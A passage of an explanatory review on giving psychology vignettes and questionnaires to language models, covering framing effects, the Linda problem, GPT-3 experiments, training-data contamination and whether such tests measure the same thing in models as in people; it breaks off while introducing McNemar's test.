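# Human cognitive-bias experiments on language models: what questionnaire and multiple-choice tests can and cannot show

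## How a psychology experiment becomes a prompt

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard, such as a rule of probability or the requirement that a person give the same answer to two questions that mean the same thing. For example, in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988), consumers rated ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". Both labels describe the same meat, yet consumers rated the "lean" beef more favourably, though the gap narrowed once they had tasted it. Psychologists call mistakes a bias only when many people make them in the same direction.

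Researchers usually study biases with vignettes, short written scenarios followed by a question. In the early 2020s they began giving the same vignettes to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it answers a question by producing one token after another. Its developers do not program in preferences or rules for judging risks. Any such tendencies come from training, and a behavioural test is one way to find them.

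### The experiment with people

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students brief questionnaires in a classroom. One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. They could choose Program A, which would save 200 people, or Program B, which offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group 72 per cent chose A. Another 155 respondents read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. They could choose Program C, under which 400 people would die, or Program D, which offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C.

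Programmes A and C are the same, since 600 − 400 = 200, and B and D are the same gamble. Someone may reasonably prefer the certain outcome, or the gamble, which also saves 200 people on average. But neither preference explains why most people chose the certain option under one wording and the gamble under the other.

Each person sees one version and answers once, because someone who saw both could notice the match and answer consistently. A single answer therefore can't reveal the bias, since a student who picks A may simply like certainty. The evidence is the difference between the group averages, here 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 11 points. A bias score is a number like this one, computed from the difference between the answers to two versions of a question. The human direction is the direction in which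 the change of wording moves people's answers, here towards the certain option when the outcomes are worded as lives saved.

Some items, unlike the disease problem, have a right answer, so a grader can mark a response wrong without comparing it with a second group's answers. Tversky and Kahneman, for example, asked 150 respondents to consider two choices together: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most respondents (73%) picked the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite pair, which is better whatever happens because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

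### From questionnaire to prompt

A psychology questionnaire needs little change to become a prompt. The researcher writes two versions of each question that differ only in a feature that should not matter, and adds an instruction about how to answer. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) documents a typical layout, used to give personality questionnaires to three chat models. The prompt opens with a request to respond with a single letter or number, followed by the questionnaire's own instruction, the statement to judge, and the answer codes with their meanings. It ends with "Answer:" so that the natural next token is one of the codes.

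In a single-shot test, the model answers each question once, in a new conversation, with no feedback or follow-up. The new conversations serve the same purpose as the separate groups in the human study. A model computes each token from everything earlier in the conversation, so if it saw both wordings in one conversation, its answer to the first would become part of the input to the second. Such carry-over can be large. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models' descriptions of themselves drifted towards the socially desirable end of each trait, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as questionnaire items accumulated.

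A psychology experiment can collect answers from 150 students in a classroom, while a researcher testing a model usually sends the same prompt many times and counts the answers. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how one is chosen. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes takes less probable ones. If 72 of 100 runs return "A", the researcher treats this as equivalent to 72 per cent of students choosing "A".

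Repeated runs of a model are only a loose substitute for human participants. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of validity problems in this research, points out that a thousand runs share one set of trained parameters. An analyst who counts them as a thousand independent participants gets confidence intervals that are too narrow. Sühr and colleagues found that at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most questionnaire items every time, so averaging over runs added little. One way they got variation was to put one of 100 invented personas before the question. A set of differently worded vignettes with the same structure is probably a better substitute for a group of participants, and Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) recommend such sets in *Machine Psychology*.

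The last step is to read off the answer, and here the details matter more than one might expect. Sühr and colleagues let GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce a single token and recorded it if it matched an answer code. Anything else they scored as 3, the midpoint of the five-point scale, so a refusal entered the data as a neutral opinion. For Llama 2, a model whose trained parameters Meta has published, they read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly. They kept only the set $T$ of tokens that match an answer code and rescaled their probabilities $p'$ to add up to one:

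$$p_t = \frac{p'_t}{\sum_{j \in T} p'_j}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "A", 0.10 to "B" and 0.60 to other tokens. Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. This discards the other tokens, which might have begun a refusal or an explanation. However, the method needs only one call to get the whole distribution over the two answers, without sampling.

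The same model can get very different bias scores depending on whether they are calculated from its answer probabilities or from its text at temperature 0. Suppose a change of wording lowers the probability of A from 0.51 to 0.49. The bias is 2 points when measured from the probabilities, but 100 points when measured from the text, because the answer flips from A to B in every run. If the probability instead drops from 0.99 to 0.55, the bias is 44 points in the probabilities and zero in the text, because the answer stays A.

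Neither way of reading the answer lets the model first generate reasoning tokens, the pieces of text it produces while working towards an answer. Hagendorff and colleagues describe an alternative in which the researcher adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", lets the model write at length, and has it put its final answer after a fixed marker that a program can find.

What counts as an answer depends on the answer format, the form in which the respondent must give it. Bias experiments use four, and any of them would do for the ground beef:

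| Answer format | A ground-beef question in that format | Bias score for "75% lean" against "25% fat" |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: pick one of the listed options, including yes or no | Would you buy this beef, yes or no? | Difference in the share of "yes" |
| Rating scale | How greasy is this beef, from 1 to 7? | Difference in the average rating |
| Numeric estimate | What is a fair price per pound? | Difference in the average or median price |
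| Free text | Describe this beef to a friend. | Difference in something a reader must first count, such as how many descriptions mention fat |

Forced choice makes a respondent with no preference pick something anyway. With models, the order and phrasing of the options can also affect the answer. Hagendorff and colleagues note that models tend to give more weight to whatever comes last in a prompt, and they advise testing every order of the options. They also warn that when an idea can be phrased in several ways, its probability is split among the phrasings, so the right idea can score lower than a wrong one with only one phrasing.

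### Why this became the template

Many psychology experiments, such as studies of motor learning or pupil size, need a body and cannot be run on a language model. A vignette experiment can, because it consists entirely of text. The human results are already published, so a researcher who runs the disease problem can compare the model's answers with the human figures of 72 and 22 per cent without recruiting anyone. Many items also have a standard answer that follows from arithmetic or a rule of probability. A program can easily score answers that are letters or numbers by comparing them with a key. For free text, researchers now often use another language model to classify the answers, which Hagendorff and colleagues call workable but sometimes inaccurate for long answers. They name Binz and Schulz, who gave classic vignettes to OpenAI's GPT-3 in a 2023 study, as among the first to test a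 language model for biases in this way.

*Machine Psychology*, by researchers at several universities and Google DeepMind, makes the fullest case for the method. It compares this approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model by tracing its internal computations. The paper grants that both are useful and gives practical reasons for studying behaviour. Behaviour is what users encounter. It is often too complicated to predict from what is currently known about a model's internals, and some of it appears only in very large models, where tracing is hardest. Outside researchers can also run behavioural tests on commercial models whose developers keep the internals secret.

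They also distrust questionnaires that ask a model about itself, because the answers change with the prompt, and they recommend treating such answers as facts about one model under one prompt. They prefer experiments designed so that a respondent with property X would do one thing and a respondent without it would do another. However, something other than X may produce the same behaviour, and only a good control can rule that out. A respondent with X may also fail to show the behaviour, just as people who can do arithmetic sometimes get easy sums wrong. Paired prompts are the simplest kind of control, because each version serves as the baseline for the other.

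Hagendorff and colleagues criticize how researchers had used the method up to 2024. Many studies copied vignettes word for word from the psychology literature, so the same text may have been in a model's training data. Contamination, the presence of a test or discussions of it in training data, can distort a bias test in either direction. A model may reproduce the famous human result published with the original vignette, or give the answer that a textbook explanation calls correct. Hagendorff and colleagues also report evidence from several studies that human-like biases had largely disappeared from the newest models of the time, but they cannot tell whether better reasoning or leaked tests were responsible. They recommend keeping a task's structure and changing its wording, characters and order.

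Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for knowledge of four popular questionnaires on personality, values and morals. When an item's most informative word was blanked out, the models restored it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 restored it 79 per cent of the time. Given the list of traits, the models matched items to traits with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.94. The researchers also told each model to answer so as to reach a target score. GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

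These results are weaker evidence of memorisation than they look. When the models had to reconstruct whole items from the questionnaire's name and the item's number, their text was no more similar to the originals than a generic definition of the trait is (0.31 against 0.32). Anyone who reads English well can also see that a statement about liking parties concerns extraversion. Still, a model that can identify what an item measures and hit a chosen score could produce a profile on request. Han and colleagues tested questionnaires rather than bias vignettes, the most famous of which have circulated in textbooks and on websites for decades.

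### Whether the test measures the same thing

Even a freshly worded test may not be valid for models. Psychologists establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after, by studying people. Using the test on models also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same property in models as in people.

Sühr and colleagues give a plain version of the mathematics. Let $W$ be the hidden trait, say extraversion, and $X$ the answers to the questionnaire. A simple measurement model is $X = \lambda W + \varepsilon$, in which $\lambda$ records how strongly each item reflects the trait and $\varepsilon$ collects everything else that affects the answers. The test is invariant if

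$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

for every group $v$, where $F$ is the distribution of answers. Two equally extraverted people should have the same chances of giving each answer whether they live in Boston or San Francisco. If they do not, a difference in scores between the cities may come from the test.

To test whether models meet the condition, the researchers used a 50-item questionnaire in which some statements indicate a trait and others indicate its opposite. They reversed the scores on the second kind, then subtracted the average of those from the average of the first kind. A respondent who answers according to the content should score about zero, and a program that always answers "agree" scores 4. The average across 1,015,342 people was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, because they tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.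 GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89 per cent of the human respondents but not statistically significant.

A second experiment used a different questionnaire and 100 personas. When people answer this questionnaire, its items fall into five groups, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. None of the models reproduced that pattern. Llama 2's answers still looked excellent on the usual index of reliability, at 0.94, but the index of how well the human trait model fitted them was 0.49, against a threshold of 0.95. The human answers also missed the threshold, at 0.79 for the simplest version of the trait model and 0.90 for a finer one, so Llama 2 was closer to the human results than to the threshold.

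Those models date from 2023, but *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites measurements suggesting that the pattern has persisted. People's average scores on statements worded for and against a trait correlate negatively, at −0.69 to −0.82, as they should. In language models the correlation is positive, at +0.61 to +0.81. Response habits unrelated to content account for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people's.

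Lin argues that "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean". He compares this to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it gives a perfectly steady reading at the top of its scale but reveals very little about the water. Experimental manipulations have the same problem. A prompt that begins "Everyone agrees with X" is supposed to create social pressure, but in a model it may only raise the probability of words that tend to follow such phrases. Changing one detail can also shift details that the prompt leaves out. Lin cites a pricing study in which Gui and Toubia raised a product's price from $5 to $8. The model behaved as if competitors' prices had risen too, and the simulated buyers at first bought more as the price went up.

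Not everyone accepts the objection in full. *MindShift* (2025) tested the MMPI, a long clinical personality inventory, on Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models. Prompts that described a trait strongly moved the matching scale in the expected direction in 95 to 100 per cent of cases for the large instruction-tuned models, and the paper concludes that the inventory is valid for such models. The result is weaker evidence than the paper claims, because Han and colleagues showed that models can aim at a score they have been told to reach, and a model with that skill would pass the MMPI test whether or not it had anything like a personality. Researchers also disagree about how strict the standard should be. *GYROval* notes that a widely used index of human values fails to measure the same thing across countries, and that the index's creator rejects strict invariance as a requirement.

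A personality score is useful only if it reflects some hidden trait, whereas a bias score requires only a standard and two answers that together violate it. If a model picks the certain programme when the prompt mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths, it has answered equivalent questions differently, whatever process produced the answers. This is the usual reply to the objection that models may lack human mental processes. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of four families of bias, uses "bias" for patterns that "functionally resemble human biases" and makes no claim about the process behind them. Hagendorff and colleagues add that psychologists also describe people in mental terms without being able to point to the neural activity that each term stands for.

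The reply works, but it narrows what a researcher may conclude. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) argues that the evidence required depends on the claim. A statement about one model ("its choice of the certain option falls by 50 points when the wording changes") needs answers that hold up when the researcher repeats and rephrases the test. It does not need invariance, which means that a score has the same meaning for the model and for people. The researcher must show invariance before saying that the model is as biased as the students were. A claim that the model reasons as the students did requires interventions on the model's internal computations, which no questionnaire can replace. Even for the first claim, Lin wants evidence that the psychological label fits before anyone applies it. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large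 Language Models?* (2025) describes one practical check, comparing a model's test score with its behaviour on realistic tasks.

### What survey researchers already knew

A model's sensitivity to the form of a question does not prove that it has no stable tendency to measure. Survey researchers had found the same sensitivity in people long before. They use split-ballot experiments, in which, as in the disease problem, comparable groups of respondents get different forms of one question. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, interviewers asked voters after the 2008 US presidential election which one issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five options, 58 per cent chose it. Without a list, 35 per cent named it, and 43 per cent gave an answer that was not among the five, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the list.

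Order affects people's answers too. They favour the last options they hear over the telephone and the first ones they see on a page, so Pew shuffles many of its lists, as Hagendorff and colleagues advise for models. People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out, which surveyors call acquiescence bias, so Pew prefers to offer a choice between two opposing statements. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) describes a test of that change in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In 1974 the survey's researchers turned an agree-or-disagree item about women in politics into a balanced forced choice, and the answers shifted. In 1982 they repeated the experiment with generally the same result. The agreement that Sühr and colleagues measured in chat models is thus, at least on the surface, an exaggerated form of a human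 habit.

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain what a split-ballot experiment can establish. For a factual question, such as a person's hourly pay, researchers can in principle look up the true value, and the better form of the question is the one whose answers come closer to it. Opinions have no such record, so when two forms of an opinion question give different results, the experiment shows that the answers depend on the form, but usually not which form is better. Among bias items, the two-part gamble has a better answer that anyone can work out, but the rating of a pack of beef does not. For an item like the beef rating, if a model shows a bias on a rating scale but not in a forced choice, the two scores alone cannot settle which to believe.

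## Twelve classic vignettes put to GPT-3

In June 2022, Binz and Schulz (2022), at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, gave twelve vignettes from famous psychology experiments to the largest GPT-3 model that OpenAI then offered. The vignettes in their paper, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, covered decision-making, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so each prompt had one answer. Their study did much to spread the method, according to a later letter by Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*.

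### The twelve answers

Binz and Schulz scored each answer in two ways. An answer was correct if it matched the standard solution, and human-like if it was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly, and all twelve answers counted as human-like.

| Vignette | GPT-3's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Linda problem: which description of a woman is most probable? | The one that combines two claims | Wrong |
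| Cab problem: how likely is it that a cab in an accident was blue? | 0.4 | Right |
| Does a large or a small hospital record more days on which over 60 per cent of births are boys? | About the same | Wrong (the small one) |
| Which question would best reveal why a boy is late for school? | The more informative one, in both versions | Right |
| Which of two medical tests better separates two diseases? | The less informative test | Wrong |
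| Wason's card task: which cards could show that a rule is false? | A and 7 | Right |
| Cognitive Reflection Test, three items | 10 cents, 100 minutes, 24 days | All wrong (5 cents, 5 minutes, 47 days) |
| Which of two objects switches on a machine? | The first | Right |
| Which flowers cause an allergic reaction? | The blue ones | Right |
| Would a man who took certain pills have died without one of them? | Correct for all four men | Right |

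The second mark means little if an item has only two options. The usual Linda problem offers the correct option and one that most people wrongly choose, so a program that picked at random would look human every time. Binz and Schulz therefore added a third option to such items that was neither correct nor a plausible human choice. In the Linda problem, the added option was that she belongs to the NRA, the American gun-rights organisation. A program picking at random would choose it a third of the time.

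Even with the extra option the mark is generous, because it accepts correct answers that few people give. In the card task each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces show A, K, 4 and 7. The respondent must test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Most people turn over A and 4, but only A and 7 can break the rule. In the cab problem, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time identifies the cab as blue. People commonly neglect how rare blue cabs are. Bayes's rule takes it into account:

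$$P(\text{blue} \mid \text{witness says blue}) = \frac{0.15 \times 0.80}{0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20} \approx 0.41$$

GPT-3's answers to both problems were better than the typical human answer, and both went into the total of twelve human-like responses.

### Four altered versions

The vignettes were famous enough that they, or close copies, were probably in GPT-3's training data, so Binz and Schulz did not conclude that GPT-3 could pass for a human participant. They altered four of the vignettes to test whether GPT-3 would still answer as well.

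For the cab problem, they kept the story but asked how likely it was that the cab was black. The story mentions only green and blue cabs, yet GPT-3 answered 0.2, the witness's error rate. If GPT-3 had reached its earlier answer of 0.4 by weighing the witness's report against the mix of cabs, it should have put black at or near zero. The failure makes the 0.4 look more like a remembered answer, though GPT-3 may have handled the original numbers properly and failed on a question with a false premise.

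The altered card task changed only the order of the cards, from A, K, 4, 7 to 4, 7, A, K. The right answer stayed the same, but GPT-3 switched to A and K. This is the cleanest of the four alterations because the two prompts differ only in something irrelevant. It shows that the answer depended on the order, but not why. GPT-3 may have memorised the solution together with the usual order, or it may have given more weight to the cards at the end of the list. The original prompt also mistakenly describes cards with a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, and then shows letters. GPT-3 gave the textbook answer anyway, which is a further hint that it had memorised the solution.

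The third alteration was to the bat-and-ball problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Binz and Schulz changed "the ball" to "the bat" in the second condition, so that the bat costs a dollar more than itself. This is impossible and doesn't determine the ball's price, but GPT-3 still answered 10 cents, the usual wrong answer to the original. It seems to have responded to the familiar problem instead of the one in the prompt. People make similar slips. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's. Binz and Schulz called GPT-3's mistakes on the altered vignettes unlike human ones, but they had no human answers to the same versions to compare them with.

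Finally, the researchers turned the story about deadly pills into one about coloured objects that make a box sound. GPT-3 answered that a green object alone would make the box sound, but its next answer was that it would not. The last question asked why the green object did not work, so its wording encouraged the contradiction.

Binz and Schulz wrote only one version of each alteration and designed it to confuse the model. The four alterations show that such failures existed in GPT-3, but not how common they were. People are sensitive to wording too. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, both people and several models did better on Wason's task when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary.

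### Gambles, slot machines and wine casks

Binz and Schulz then ran experiments in which a program writes each problem. They gave GPT-3 over 13,000 choices between two gambles and measured its regret, the difference in expected winnings between the better gamble and the chosen one. Only the largest of the four GPT-3 models did better than chance, and people did better still.

Binz and Schulz also used the gambles to look for six biases in GPT-3's answer probabilities, and found three. GPT-3 gave a probability of 0.20 to choosing a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing over a sure $2,400. When Binz and Schulz removed the same 66 per cent chance of $2,400 from both options, so that neither was certain, the probability rose to 0.39. People shift in the same direction, which psychologists call the certainty effect.

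Another experiment used two-armed bandits, in which a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns from the payouts which is better. The program dictated the first four choices, and the player then had either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful with six choices left, and people do it more often then than when they have only one. GPT-3 earned more than the human participants, with an average regret of 2.72 against 3.24. But it did not favour the less familiar machine when more choices remained, so its good score came from a different strategy, which a vignette would not have revealed.

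In the wine-cask experiment, GPT-3 read descriptions of 20 wine casks in which substances A, B and C were present or absent. In one version, A caused both B and C, so adding B by hand should not affect C. In the other, B caused A, which caused C, so adding B should raise C. GPT-3's predictions about adding B were right for the first version, but it made the same predictions for the second. Binz and Schulz concluded that its success had probably been accidental. If they had tested only the first version, GPT-3 would have appeared capable of causal reasoning.

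In the journal version, also titled *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) argued that generated problems can't have been in the training data. That is true of the exact text, but published papers describe the designs and the usual human results. Binz and Schulz also reran 2,500 of the gambles with twelve different wordings. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people with ten of them, and its results with the other two were indistinguishable from chance. Wording still mattered, but with thousands of problems they could measure how much.

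### Ten answers to each vignette

A single answer at temperature 0 also doesn't show how much a model's answers vary. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models each of twelve tasks ten times, at default settings, in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. The tasks included Wason's cards, the hospital problem and the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors.

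The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. GPT-4, the best of the seven models, solved a problem about the reliability of an AIDS test in five runs out of ten. Across all tasks, it gave a correct answer with sound reasoning 69 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 model.

Going by the published proportions, the seven models gave about 419 wrong answers, of which only about 80 (19 per cent) matched the human bias that the task was meant to reveal. The share was highest for Claude 2, at a little over a third. The other wrong answers were mostly faulty arithmetic, broken logic, or a good argument followed by the wrong conclusion. Bard, for example, worked out in one explanation that two cards needed turning and then named only one in its final answer.

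The apparent contradiction with Binz and Schulz's twelve out of twelve may come from differences between the studies. They used different models and settings, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also marked the explanation, so a correct answer with bad reasoning did not count as human-like. How human a model appears therefore depends partly on whether the researcher also reads the text around the answer.

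Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also used easier versions of three tasks, which people solve more often than the classic ones. The models mostly did not benefit, and GPT-4's score on Wason's task fell from nine out of ten to six. They suggest that the classic wording was more familiar from training.

### Does the model recognise the experiment?

One way to look for contamination is to see whether a model names the problem. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem in nine of ten runs of the classic version and in none of the easier version. Bard named the Linda problem every time. No model named any of the other problems. These results are weak evidence in either direction, since a model can have seen a puzzle without naming it.

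*CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of people and models on published experiments, tested whether models recognised an experiment by showing them its materials and asking for the title of the paper it came from. Models with downloadable parameters gave the exact title 0.11 per cent of the time, and proprietary models 3.26 per cent. Recognition did not appear to affect how closely a model's answers fitted the human data. However, most published experiments are far less famous than the Linda problem, and a model may know a puzzle well without knowing the title of the paper.

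Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied how easily a model could recognise an experiment. Some prompts named the experiment and others presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent. One experiment was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which a participant judges the length of lines after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. People follow the group about 37 per cent of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never did so when the prompt left the experiment unnamed. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group in 83 per cent of trials, sometimes after stating the correct length. With invented symbols in place of lines, the figure was 39 per cent. Two Llama models stayed close to zero in the same conditions. When the prompt named the experiment and also described the model as warm and cooperative,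 the larger Llama followed the group in 46 per cent of the textbook trials but only 4 per cent of those with invented symbols, as expected if it was recalling the study.

Naming the experiment had a similar effect on the disease problem. With the original text, the gap between the gain and loss wordings in gpt-oss-120B was 2 percentage points when the prompt did not name the experiment and 62 points when it did. The gap grew to 79 points with an invented scenario, so the model was not simply recalling the published figures. Bose suggests that it may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show. Naming an experiment can also act as an instruction to behave like its participants. Bose tested only one scenario of each kind and, except for conformity, only one model.

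### Laboratory effects turned into text

Contamination is a smaller worry for effects that nobody has measured with a questionnaire. Psychologists find many of these by timing responses to a fraction of a second. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, adapted five effects for a later version of GPT-3. The time a model takes depends on the length of the text, so they replaced reaction time with the probability of the correct answer divided by the total probability of all the relevant answers. They put spaces between letters to imitate blurred print, used capitals for large type, and had the model answer with the words "left" and "right" in place of two hands.

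Four of the five effects appeared, and the fifth, anchoring, did not. People recognise a word faster after a related one. GPT-3's probability of correctly recognising a four-letter word with spaces between its letters rose from 0.56 after an unrelated word to 0.76 after a related one. People also tend to link small numbers with the left and large numbers with the right. When GPT-3 had to sort numbers by size, its probability of answering correctly was 0.91 if the instructions matched that link and 0.74 if they reversed it.

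Shaki and colleagues argue that GPT-3 can't have copied these effects from papers about them. Its training data probably contained the papers, but it would be far-fetched for a model to learn from them that people respond faster and therefore raise the probability of an answer token. Contamination is thus a weaker objection to these results than to answers to famous vignettes. But translating the experiments into text raises other doubts. Capital letters are only loosely like large print, and the results depended on details of the prompt. The word-recognition effect vanished when the related word stood alone instead of in a sentence. When GPT-3 compared numbers printed in capitals or small letters, the effect ran in the human direction if the question used "smaller" and "larger" and in the opposite direction if it used "less" and "greater".

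### The classic tests on newer models

Recent models often avoid the classic mistakes. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, rewrote Wason's task as a check-in agent's rule about passports. In English, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer in 85 to 100 per cent of runs, compared with 19 per cent of human participants. In Russian, GPT-4o was right in only 45 per cent of runs, slightly below the human rate in that language. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) asked models to answer as particular people would, and the models often still didn't show the biases. In one task, every model chose the option with the best odds, which only 30 per cent of people do.

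The broadest claim comes from *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), which repeated classic cognitive tests on the latest commercial models and found that they no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported. The paper gives this result in one sentence, without scores or a list of the tests, and the rest of the study gives reason to interpret it cautiously.

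Avena and colleagues tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without reasoning tokens before the answer. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 textbook probability exercises and 0.59 on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. The models solved most well-known paradoxes almost perfectly, but accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on average when the same mathematics appeared in a new story. In one disguised problem from the companion collection by Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability*, the cabs become 54 red and 6 green apples, and the witness becomes a blindfolded man who can tell the colours apart by touch 85 per cent of the time.

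Another problem changes the Monty Hall game so that switching doors, the right choice in the original, is wrong. The three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden sheep", which the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, chooses at random among the other doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the chance was only one half. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the golden sheep as the car, so the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching.

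The absence of classic errors could therefore come from better reasoning or from leaked tests, the same doubt Hagendorff and colleagues had about earlier models. The drop on disguised problems suggests that models remembered the originals, but a new story can also make a problem harder, and Avena and colleagues did not check this by giving both versions to people. The drop may also understate the role of memory, because some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle behind the disguise. Better reasoning probably accounts for part of the improvement, since models that generated reasoning tokens generally did better on the misleading problems, and the best of them reached 0.84.

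The scores also record only whether an answer was right, so they don't show how many of the remaining errors were the ones people typically make. They depend on the answer format, too. Avena and colleagues also gave the models almost all of the questions in multiple-choice form, and accuracy was higher than with open questions. They suggest that seeing the correct option can help a model work out how to solve the problem.

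## The Linda problem: picking an option or stating probabilities

GPT-3 gave the wrong answer to the Linda problem when Binz and Schulz tested it, as most people do. The problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, describes Linda as a single 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and very bright. As a student she studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Respondents then judge whether it is more likely that (a) Linda is a bank teller or (b) she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

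In the original study, 85 per cent of people chose (b), according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018). Later researchers found the same error, at varying rates, among students, children, experts and people with statistical training.

Choosing (b) breaks the conjunction rule, which holds that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Write B for "Linda is a bank teller" and A for "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Every bank teller either is or is not active in the movement, so

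$$P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(\text{not } A \text{ and } B)$$

The last term cannot be below zero, so $P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$, however Linda is described. Psychologists call the error the conjunction fallacy. The usual explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

### How people read the question

Some psychologists doubted that the answers showed a mistake about probability. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes their objection that respondents may understand "probability" and "and" differently from the experimenters. In everyday speech, a "probable" story may just be a coherent one. Respondents who see statement (a) beside (b) can also take (a) to mean "Linda is a bank teller who is not a feminist". They are then comparing P(A and B) with P(not A and B), and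 (b) is the right answer if more than half of the bank tellers who fit the description are feminists.

Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, list another explanation, that people average the probabilities of the parts. Someone who gives 0.05 to "bank teller" and 0.90 to "feminist" would then give 0.475 to both together.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) cites experiments published between 1991 and 2009 as evidence that the fallacy persists when the question is reworded to rule out misreadings. Other changes to the problem do help. *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (2024) notes that the two-option version is easier to solve than the longer list of statements about Linda that Tversky and Kahneman also used. Chadimová and colleagues cite research in which people made fewer reasoning errors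 when the problem used frequencies or showed one group inside another. It is easier to see that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers when the question asks how many of 100 women like Linda belong to each group.

The error rate also depends on the events. Costello and Watts (*Surprisingly Rational*, 2012) point out that Tversky and Kahneman designed the Linda problem to produce the fallacy, and that most conjunctions do not produce it. People commit it more often when one event is much more probable than the other, and when one is likely given the other. So there is no single human error rate to compare a model with.

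### New names, same logic

The Linda problem is so famous that a model may know the answer without applying the conjunction rule. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to find out whether models apply the rule or just recall the answer. They say a model has token bias if its answers shift in a predictable direction when words that do not affect a problem's logic are changed. They generated hundreds of new conjunction problems and gave them to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

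Each problem came in an original and an altered version. The researchers looked at the pairs in which a model solved one version and failed the other. Let $n_{12}$ be the number it solved only in the original version and $n_{21}$ the number it solved only in the altered version. If the alteration made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how unequal they are:

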